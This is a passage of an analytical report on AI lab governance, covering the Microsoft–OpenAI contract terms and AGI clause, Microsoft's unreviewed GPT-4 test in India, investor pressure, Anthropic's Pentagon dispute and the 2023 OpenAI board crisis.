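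It is less clear how long Microsoft keeps its rights to the weights of an internal model. "Beyond that" probably means "apart from internal models". An internal model, including its weights, would then count as research IP, and Microsoft's rights to it would end by 2030 at the latest. But the sentence could also mean that no weights count as research IP, in which case Microsoft might keep its rights to them for longer. Lockwood, in his notes on the announcement, also finds the distinction between research and non-research IP unclear. On both readings, Microsoft has some right to models that OpenAI never meant to release, at least until 2030 or verified AGI.

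Two other terms look like safety limits but may not be. Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but if it uses OpenAI's IP to do so before anyone has declared AGI, its models are subject to "compute thresholds", presumably a limit on the computing power used for training. These thresholds were well above what the leading models of the time had needed, so they would not have stopped Microsoft from matching those models. OpenAI became free to release open-weight models, which anyone can download, if they meet "requisite capability criteria". The criteria could be meant to keep dangerous models off the internet, or to protect Microsoft from a free competitor to the models it sells.

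Microsoft's hold on OpenAI's computing began to loosen in June 2024, when Microsoft made an exception to let OpenAI use Oracle's machines, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Partnerships Beyond Control* (2025). It loosened further in October 2025, when Microsoft lost its right of first refusal, though OpenAI also committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. None of these changes reduced Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models.

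### April 2026: what the companies announced and what others inferred

These terms lasted six months. On 27 February 2026, when Amazon announced its $50 billion investment, Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that Microsoft's license was still exclusive and that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April they announced an amended agreement. Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) noted that OpenAI was in court against Musk that morning.

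The announcement from OpenAI (2026) is much shorter than the one from October, and leaves several subjects out:

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Models built after AGI | Included, with "appropriate safety guardrails" | No mention |
| Research IP | Through 2030 or until verified AGI | No mention |
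| Panel to verify AGI | Yes | No mention |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |
| Where OpenAI can sell | Some products only on Microsoft's cloud | Any cloud, but products launch first on Microsoft's unless it can't and chooses not to support them |

Many commentators concluded that the AGI clause was gone. Willison presented this as his own reading of the words "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and cited The Verge as reaching the same conclusion. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, stated more definitely that the wording meant the clause was gone.

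They are clearly right that reaching AGI can no longer end the payments. It can't end Microsoft's exclusivity either, because Microsoft has already given that up. But the companies did not say that they had abolished the panel, or that Microsoft's research rights no longer end at AGI. An amendment normally leaves in force any terms it doesn't mention, so these may still be in the contract. But the companies described the new deal as a simplification, so they may equally have deleted them.

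The two companies' summaries also don't show whether the guardrail condition survived. Even if it did, it may have no effect. The October condition applied to "models post-AGI", and if the companies have removed the process for establishing that AGI has arrived, it isn't clear when the condition would start to apply. They might have dropped the condition, or replaced it with a safety term that covers every model, which would be an improvement.

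### Who could use a model that OpenAI won't release?

Suppose OpenAI trains a model that is exceptionally good at attacking power grids but mediocre at most other work. OpenAI decides not to release it because testers can't get it to reliably refuse requests for help with such attacks. Could Microsoft still use the model?

Under the 2019 deal, the AGI clause would not have helped OpenAI, because this model can't do most economically valuable work. Whether OpenAI could withhold the model would have depended on the ordinary license terms. OpenAI's announcement that it would license "some" of its pre-AGI technology suggests that it could choose which models to hand over, but the announcement doesn't change the contract. The board could have tried to withhold the model by declaring it AGI anyway, but that would have stretched the definition badly, and Microsoft would have had good grounds to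 challenge it.

The profit test reportedly in place from 2023 would have made such a declaration even harder to defend, because OpenAI would have had to argue that a model it refused to sell could generate about $100 billion in profit.

Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's rights to the model depend on how the contract classifies it. If OpenAI built it for internal use only, it is research IP, and Microsoft has rights to it through 2030 unless the panel verifies AGI first. If OpenAI built it as a product but decided not to release it after testing, Microsoft could argue that it was never "intended" for internal use only and falls under the model license, which runs through 2032. In both cases, Microsoft has some rights, and the guardrail condition does not apply because the model came before AGI.

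But the same model might also be good enough at other work for the panel to verify it as AGI. Microsoft would then lose its rights to the model if it counts as internal, but keep them, with guardrails, if it counts as a product. OpenAI would therefore have a reason to label its most dangerous models as internal from the start.

According to the April 2026 summary, Microsoft has a license to "models and products" through 2032. The summary does not distinguish between released and unreleased models, so Microsoft may already be entitled to a model that OpenAI has not released. The license is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI could also license that model to Amazon or anyone else, but those companies would need OpenAI's agreement.

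The public terms establish only that OpenAI's refusal to release a model does not, by itself, end Microsoft's rights to it. Those IP rights may not include a right to release the model to the public. The published summaries omit the terms that would decide this, such as whether OpenAI must deliver the weights when training ends or only at launch, whether Microsoft may launch a model before OpenAI does, and whether research IP is for study alone. They also do not show whether OpenAI's safety framework binds Microsoft, or whether the joint Deployment Safety Board could stop a launch that one of the companies wanted. Microsoft might also decide for itself that the model was too dangerous to release.

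### Was the AGI clause a safety measure?

There is decent evidence that OpenAI took the AGI clause seriously. The definition of AGI came from its Charter, and the board of a nonprofit whose stated mission was to make AGI benefit everyone had the power to apply it. If the technology became as powerful as the founders expected, the board could take it back from a company that had a duty to make money from it. Very few investors accept a contract that lets the other side end their rights just when the venture is most successful. Willison quotes the columnist Matt Levine, who in 2023 imagined the board paying Microsoft its capped return and ending the relationship.

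Even so, the clause determined who would control AGI without setting any standard for its safety. OpenAI could still have sold AGI without any testing. In practice, a dangerous model is more likely to fall short of AGI, and a board worried about such a model could not honestly have used the clause.

A declaration would also have been very hard to use as an emergency measure. Until 2024 Microsoft supplied essentially all of OpenAI's computing, so the board would have been cutting off the company that owned the machines OpenAI ran on. Because a declaration could save OpenAI a great deal of money, Microsoft and perhaps a court would have suspected a financial motive even if the board was sincere. The board's authority was also fragile, as most of its members lost their seats within days of trying to remove Altman in November 2023.

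The clause's later history better supports the view that it was a commercial bargaining tool. By 2023 the companies had linked AGI to investors' profits. The Information described the 2025 talks as a duel over AGI, and The Decoder called AGI a bargaining chip. In October 2025 the companies gave up most of the clause's force as part of a deal that also settled share ownership and cloud purchases. Six months later they removed AGI from the revenue terms too. OpenAI never publicly declared AGI in those years.

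Even if the clause had a safety purpose, the threat of a declaration may also have helped OpenAI get the guardrail wording or better terms on computing. Records of those talks might show this if they become public. But OpenAI could trade the clause away because the only other party that could enforce it was Microsoft, which wanted it gone. For the clause to survive a renegotiation, OpenAI's founders would have needed to give somebody else, such as a regulator or an independent trustee, the power to veto its removal.

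## Have investors pushed labs to release sooner or loosen their limits?

Microsoft had access to some of OpenAI's models before their release, and at least once it made one available to the public without the safety review that both companies had agreed on. This is the clearest known case of an investor bypassing a safety commitment. More often, investors press a lab by asking it to move faster or by attaching conditions to their money, and the lab can still refuse. Investors can also support a lab's commitments, and several had the chance to do so in 2026, when the US government punished Anthropic for keeping two limits on military use of its models.

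### The test in India

The Deployment Safety Board, the two companies' joint review body, was meant to consider powerful models before their first release or "downstream deployment", which would include use in a product such as Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Microsoft told the UK government that the review focused on safety and alignment (whether a model reliably does what its makers intend) and included finding out what a model could do. So the board should have considered a report on GPT-4's risks before Bing's users saw any of the model's answers.

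In 2022 Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4, without the board's clearance, on Bing users in India who didn't know they were using it. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which relays the New Yorker investigation by Farrow and Marantz.

When The New York Times reported the test in June 2024, a Microsoft spokesman denied that it had used GPT-4. The company later confirmed that Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model, and that the joint board had not reviewed them beforehand.

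OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance. According to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), an OpenAI employee brought it up with one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which neither Altman nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had mentioned it.

The directors were badly informed about other launches too. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on social media, GeekWire reports. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board knowing. Toner wasn't surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed", but she thought it showed that OpenAI's processes for such decisions were inadequate. Altman said that ChatGPT was a research preview of existing technology and that the board had been discussing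 a chat product for months, but he acknowledged that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about this release. Nothing in GeekWire's account suggests that Microsoft wanted to keep the launch from the board, so the failure seems to have been OpenAI's own.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the India test in Musk's case. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she said the model itself did not present a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", with safety processes that people could be sure others were following.

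Campbell's point is persuasive because a review is most useful when a model turns out to be more dangerous than its makers expected. If product managers can skip the review whenever they think a model is safe, the review will catch only dangers they already suspect. The habit of skipping reviews also becomes harder to change as models become more capable and launches are worth more.

Microsoft could fairly say that companies routinely find faults by testing a product on a small group. It would have a harder time arguing that a limited experiment isn't a deployment, because by its own description, members of the public were getting answers from the model inside a Microsoft product.

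Microsoft bypassed the board, breaking its own promise and ignoring OpenAI's reported advice. The board relied on Microsoft's product team to bring it the model. Microsoft owned the search engine and evidently had a working copy of the model, so it could start the test without any action by OpenAI.

OpenAI also had a strong reason to avoid a quarrel, because it had been negotiating a $10 billion investment from Microsoft since the summer of 2022. The deal closed in January 2023. It is not known whether OpenAI's managers kept quiet about the test for that reason.

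Microsoft may have overridden OpenAI's advice again a few months later. According to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of launching a Bing chatbot built on the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft launched it anyway, but told the UK government that GPT-4 had gone through the joint review. That could be true of the full launch, though not of the test in India, in which case Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning but did not bypass the board.

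### The $100 million target

The court documents also contain evidence of ordinary commercial pressure. In notes from 2022, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's vice president of applied AI and partnerships, wrote that the goal people at the company cited most was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI needed that revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment, which might reach $10 billion. In her deposition, Murati recalled Altman telling her that OpenAI had to hit the target for Microsoft to keep investing.

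This evidence is good but indirect. Murati wrote the notes at the time, so they don't depend on her memory years later. But they record Altman's account of what Nadella and Scott had said. A chief executive who wants his staff to sell more has some reason to present the target as an investor's demand. Even if Altman exaggerated, his employees worked that year believing their funding depended on sales.

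Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a goal of earning the full $92 billion return on its OpenAI investment, as Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports. But OpenAI didn't need much persuading to pursue returns for Microsoft. In February 2021, while negotiating an earlier investment, Altman wrote to Microsoft's team that his preference was "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

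Nadella's messages about ChatGPT are more direct. In mid-January 2023 he texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for it. Altman hoped to be ready by the end of the month but said the date was flexible. He said the only real reason to hurry was that OpenAI was short of capacity. When he asked whether Nadella had a preference, Nadella replied, "Overall getting this in place sooner is best."

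Two weeks later Nadella asked how many subscribers OpenAI had added. Altman replied that legal issues had delayed charging users. He also said OpenAI had 6 million daily users, the most it could serve, and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. The $20-a-month subscription began on 1 February.

Nadella was pressing OpenAI to earn money from ChatGPT, which was already public, not to release a new model or relax a limit. Starting a subscription doesn't by itself make a model more dangerous. OpenAI also briefly delayed the launch because of the legal issues, and GeekWire reports no complaint from Nadella about the delay.

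The available record doesn't show that OpenAI dropped any safety step because of the $100 million target or Nadella's messages. GeekWire reports that OpenAI expanded its sales and marketing team and built a business serving other companies, but does not report that it cut short a test or set aside a warning to meet the target. Musk's lawyers would have had good reason to use an email linking revenue to a skipped test, so the apparent absence of one is some evidence that this didn't happen. That evidence is limited, because their case was about OpenAI abandoning its nonprofit mission, and they may not have searched for such an email.

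Revenue targets could also have affected safety without leaving such an email. If OpenAI filled its next fifty jobs with salespeople, it may have hired fewer people to test models, and nobody would have recorded a cancelled test. But any large investment brings some pressure of this sort. Under cross-examination, Campbell accepted that OpenAI probably needed significant funding to build AGI. She maintained, however, that building superintelligence without the right safety measures would not fit the mission of the organisation she had joined.

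### What Anthropic refused, and what the government did

In Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, the pressure came from a customer. But Anthropic's largest investors also sell to the military, so they had to decide which side to help and how openly.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the department already allowed some uses that its ordinary terms did not, such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

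In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei wrote to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, that Claude could not yet be trusted to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law wouldn't be enough.

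Anthropic could not enforce either limit technically. Once the department or its contractor had a model, Anthropic could not see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. As contract terms, the limits would hold only if the department agreed to them and followed them.

The department thought the military should decide how to use lawful tools, without giving a supplier a veto. *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials also called the two exceptions unnecessary because those uses were already illegal. Michael also had a practical objection. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit, which no commander would want to do in the middle of an operation. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the department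 move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. He said that if it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which lets the department exclude a company's products from sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply essential goods, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th.

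The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as Hegseth's to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and went further, declaring that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military, so his statement, taken literally, would have forced them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic trains its models on computers it rents from two of them. The government could therefore have crippled Anthropic through its dependence on its cloud investors, even if they wanted to keep working with it.

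The formal letter that Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower. It excluded Anthropic's products from contracts involving national security systems.

OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. Altman said it also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Amodei called the reported safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo. Amazon announced its $50 billion investment in OpenAI on the day of the order too, which made it a large investor in both the company losing the Pentagon's work and the company taking it over.

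### What the investors did

Of the three cloud companies, Microsoft gave Anthropic the strongest public help. On 10 March, the day after Anthropic sued, Microsoft asked the court in California to suspend the designation temporarily. Microsoft (2026) explained in its brief that it had built Anthropic's technology into products it sold to the department. The government had allowed itself six months to stop using Claude but had allowed contractors no time. Officials had never publicly used this power against an American company before. Most of the brief is about the costs to contractors like Microsoft, which would have to find and replace Anthropic's technology in their products, and about the risk that officials would use such designations in other contract disputes.

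Microsoft also said that AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or put the country in a position where machines could "independently start a war". The first limit closely matches one of Anthropic's. The second is much narrower than Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare, because it would allow a machine to choose and kill its own targets in a war that people had started. Microsoft wanted time for the two sides to negotiate, and they might have settled on weaker limits. It did not ask the court to protect Anthropic's terms.

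Amazon had far more money in Anthropic but was less outspoken. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Hegseth shortly before the designation became official. Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the company came up, two people briefed on the meeting told Albergotti. But Amazon belonged to a trade group, the Information Technology Industry Council, which expressed concern in a 4 March letter about the use of such a designation in "a procurement dispute". The letter didn't name Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026).

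Google also relied mainly on others to speak. *Tech industry rallies behind Anthropic in Pentagon fight* lists it among the companies whose trade groups later filed a brief opposing the designation. The groups argued that officials had taken powers meant to counter sabotage by foreign adversaries and used them against a contractor they disagreed with. Google and Amazon also said that Anthropic's models would remain available to their commercial customers, according to The AI Report's *Major Tech Firms Back Anthropic in Lawsuit*. The statement was modest but useful, because Anthropic makes much of its revenue through their clouds and Hegseth had just told contractors to stop dealing with the company.

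Some of the companies' workers wanted them to do more. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reports that groups representing employees at Amazon, Google and Microsoft published an open letter urging executives to reject the Pentagon's demands.

An investor may stay silent for reasons other than indifference. One told Albergotti that speaking out might inflame the administration, and another said Anthropic had asked it to say nothing. If the second account is right, some of the apparent lack of support resulted from Anthropic's own request.

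Amodei discussed the dispute privately with Jassy and other major investors and partners, according to Reuters. Two venture capital firms, Lightspeed and Iconiq, talked to Anthropic's executives and other investors about possible solutions, and some investors contacted people they knew in the administration. The investors mainly wanted to prevent a ban on Claude among all Pentagon contractors, which could have badly damaged Anthropic's sales to businesses. They told Anthropic that they supported the company and wanted a solution. Some were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised officials. One person briefed on the matter said, "It's an ego and diplomacy problem."

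Smaller shareholders were divided over the limits themselves. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, interviewed six Anthropic investors. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap said he did not agree with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected its views but said that America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities "with far fewer constraints". Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought the dispute would help the company on balance, and that Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't. Anthropic had about 270 investors besides the largest, so these views are weak evidence of what most of them thought, and the largest had far more influence.

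None of these reports describes an investor telling Anthropic to drop either limit or threatening to withhold money or chips. Investors pressed Amodei to be more diplomatic and to find a settlement, which might have meant weaker limits. Several supported Anthropic against the designation, but fewer supported the two limits themselves. Among the large companies, the best example is Microsoft's partial endorsement. But much of the reporting relies on unnamed sources, and investors would rather appear loyal, so a blunter demand could have gone unreported.

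It also mattered that keeping the limits cost Anthropic fairly little revenue. The contract was worth about 1% of its annual revenue, according to a Bloomberg estimate that Mathews cites. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store that week, and some investors told Reuters that Amodei could not appear to give in without alienating employees and customers. The designation threatened Anthropic much more than the lost contract did, but investors could oppose it without wanting Anthropic to change its terms. Their behaviour would be more informative if a safety limit had cost them a large part of their own cloud revenue.

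Whatever Jassy told Hegseth, Amazon kept funding Anthropic, adding about $5 billion between June and November 2026. This helped Anthropic survive the dispute with its limits in place. But Amazon was also buying more of a business whose sales were growing very quickly.

### When Amazon raised the alarm

Amazon warned government officials about Anthropic's models that summer. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-use version of its more powerful Mythos 5. GeekWire, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Jassy told the Treasury secretary and others that Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to get information that could help with cyberattacks. At least five companies, including Amazon, reportedly raised concerns with officials in the day or so before the government acted.

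The government then suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals. To comply, Anthropic had to switch them off for everyone. The company called the vulnerabilities "relatively simple" and said people could find them with other public models. Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, told the Journal that Amazon's report showed Fable 5 finding bugs in at least four programs, but that this was far from dangerous information.

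Here Amazon's actions contributed to a model's withdrawal, even though it owned part of the lab and earned money from selling the lab's models, so we can't assume that cloud investors always want models released sooner. Amazon may have been sincerely worried, since it runs computers for a huge number of customers whom hackers might attack. But it also sells competing models, and Morris's assessment suggests that the danger was modest. Amazon said that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't disclose those discussions, so outsiders can't judge its motives. The reports also don't establish that Jassy asked for the models to be withdrawn.

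### How the Pentagon dispute stands

The government used two laws against Anthropic, and federal courts have reached opposite results on them.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August 2026 that the first designation was illegal. The law it relied on covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo by Michael, and Lin found nothing in the record that explained how Anthropic could disable or alter a model the department was already using. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising the government. She added that the department was free to choose a different supplier.

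The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The 2018 law behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority didn't require a bad motive. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic couldn't access a deployed model, but it trained each new version, and the department would need new versions.

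The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin thought it was retaliating against Anthropic's public criticism. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and that the Constitution's protection of speech did not prevent this.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning is worse for safety commitments generally because, if it stands, the government can treat a lab's openly stated limit on its model as a national security threat. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. An investor that sells to the military would then have a stronger reason to want the labs it backs to comply, because a lab's refusal could disrupt the investor's own contracts.

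On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still listed as open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can continue removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

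## Why did OpenAI's board fail to remove its chief executive?

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman. By the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire him gave up their seats.

OpenAI's directors had the authority to dismiss its chief executive because they ran the nonprofit that controlled the for-profit company. Microsoft had no seat on the board, and its veto did not cover who ran OpenAI. A board that can't remove a chief executive it distrusts may also struggle to stop him from releasing a model. Much of the evidence about the five-day dispute comes from Musk's lawsuit, which went to trial in the spring of 2026.

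### Why the directors acted

The board had six members, including Altman and Brockman. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Toner; and McCauley. They voted 4–0 to fire Altman, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He testified in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*) that he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left in quick succession, which gave him that majority. The three outside directors asked him for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would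 find a way to end the discussions.

Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever believed what she told him and did not check it with the other people involved. He suggested in the memo that the directors might talk to certain colleagues, but he didn't know whether they had. He testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. At the trial, he also said the board had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

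The board told the public only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Toner later testified that there was "no one single cause", and described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026). McCauley said in video testimony that employees had copied Altman's lying, which produced "a culture of deceit" (Lopatto, 2026). By the time they removed him, the directors had also learned by accident of ChatGPT's launch and of Microsoft's unreviewed test in India.

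### Friday to Sunday

The directors told Murati on Thursday night that she would be interim chief executive. On Friday she phoned Microsoft's Nadella and Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman at noon, California time, that he was being removed. Scott wrote that she sounded "like she had been run over by a truck", GeekWire reports. Nadella testified that a director should have contacted him beforehand because Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

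The board also removed Brockman as a director on Friday, and he left the company within hours. Jakub Pachocki, a senior research leader, resigned that night with a few other researchers. Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to say they would resign too. Sutskever had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way".

On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". That evening he sent Altman an explanation from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "responsible artificial intelligence"), and could file the papers as soon as the state office in Washington opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft could then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed".

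The directors also considered a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that on Saturday or Sunday he joined a call with two of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know which side had suggested it. He was "very unhappy" with the idea but remembered the other directors as much more supportive, with Toner the most supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately.

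Sutskever did not know what the obstacles were, but Microsoft's veto over mergers would have been a serious one. The board could fire Altman without Microsoft's consent, but it probably needed that consent to merge with the one rival that had a full team of managers and researchers ready to replace his.

By Sunday OpenAI's investors were pressing for Altman's return, according to *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman’s return* (Mollman, 2023). The directors seem to have considered it. In a text to Murati, the interim chief executive, Altman asked why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back" if they were now certain he had to go. The board had decided to replace Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, whom she described to Altman as "rando twitch guy". She told Altman she was "hoping Satya can help undo this", according to messages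 published in *Mira murati sam altman musk trial ouster* (2026). The board had therefore lost the support of Murati, who had supplied most of its evidence.

That night, with Altman still out, Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire him and key members of his team.

### The letter and the $25 billion offer

On Monday OpenAI's employees circulated a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the board brought Altman back and stepped down. More than 750 of them signed, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. That was nearly the whole company, and it included Sutskever.

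Microsoft had extended its job offer from Altman and his closest colleagues to anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow them. Nadella confirmed in his deposition that Microsoft estimated the cost at roughly $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and their unvested equity (shares they would receive only if they stayed). *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports a figure of up to $29 billion from Nadella's trial testimony. Even the lower figure is nearly twice the $13 billion Microsoft had committed to OpenAI. Split equally among 750 people, it is about $33 million each, though senior researchers would presumably have received far more than most.

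The staff also stood to lose a share sale. Press reports that autumn described a plan for employees to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If the company collapsed, there would be no sale, and the shares might be worth very little.

Nadella denied at the trial demanding Altman's reinstatement. He said he had been trying to reassure Microsoft's customers that their services would continue, and to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said. In his deposition, he said that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing" but was better than losing them to a competitor. McCauley said that Nadella wanted things restored.

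Both accounts can be true. Nadella could have wanted Altman back without demanding it, and he had a good commercial reason to prefer a working OpenAI to a $25 billion hiring bill. But he was also offering Altman's side a funded place to go while the board was still deciding what to do, which would have put pressure on the directors whether or not he made a demand. On Monday he also said publicly that OpenAI's governance had to change, because "surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*).

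### Fourteen candidates for the new board

By Tuesday, Altman and the directors were negotiating over who would sit on a new board, and Altman was texting Microsoft's executives for their opinions. The lawyers in Musk's case first released these texts with the names blacked out. The version shown at the trial in May 2026 included many of the names, and GeekWire listed them.

Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business. He suggested Bing Gordon, a games executive, but dropped the idea when Nadella pointed out Gordon's ties to Amazon, where he had been a director for 14 years. Nadella testified that he objected to both because of their links to Microsoft's AI competitors.

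The executives liked other candidates. Scott called Belinda Johnson, formerly of Airbnb, "great". Nadella proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former head of the Gates Foundation, and Ursula Burns, the former head of Xerox. Smith suggested two former media executives, Anne Sweeney of Disney and Leslie Kilgore of Netflix. Scott's longer list included a co-chair of Human Rights Watch and the president of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. By WIRED's count, the group discussed 14 people and rejected at least two. One of the 14, Desmond-Hellmann, joined the board in March 2024.

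Altman eventually proposed a board of D'Angelo, former US treasury secretary Larry Summers, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive who would become chairman. Smith thought Summers was "too risky". Altman said he would accept Summers to save the company and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked for Summers's phone number. That night, OpenAI announced that Altman would return with those three as directors.

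According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Summers's appointment partly supports this account, since he got the seat despite Smith's objection. D'Angelo also stayed, although he had voted to fire Altman. But neither Greene nor Gordon joined, and Altman's question suggests he wanted Microsoft's agreement before he settled.

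Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, said a for-profit corporation was "essentially choosing the board members of the nonprofit", according to California Insider. That overstates what the texts show, because the old directors also had to agree to the list. Microsoft still had considerable influence for a company with no formal role in the choice. It rejected Greene and Gordon for a purely commercial reason, although a former Google executive might have been an excellent judge of whether a model was safe to release.

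### What the board would have kept

If most of OpenAI's staff had left, the board would still have controlled a company that owned its models. The value of that control depended on Microsoft's offer to hire the staff and on Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology.

Suppose OpenAI has 800 employees and 750 of them have signed the letter. If nobody offers them jobs as a group, they have to find work separately or wait for Altman to raise money for a new company, and some will think again. Say 300 leave. If Microsoft offers everyone a job with matching pay, say 700 leave. Apart from the 750 signatures, these numbers are invented, but they make the four possible cases easy to compare:

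| | Microsoft has a license | Microsoft has no license |
|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft offers everyone a job** | The board keeps 100 staff and the models. Microsoft gets 700 staff and can use the same models. | The board keeps 100 staff and sole rights to the models. Microsoft gets 700 staff who must start again. |
| **Microsoft makes no offer** | The board keeps 500 staff and the models. Microsoft can go on selling the models, but the people who build new ones have scattered. | The board keeps 500 staff and sole rights to the models. Microsoft needs the board's cooperation to serve its customers. |

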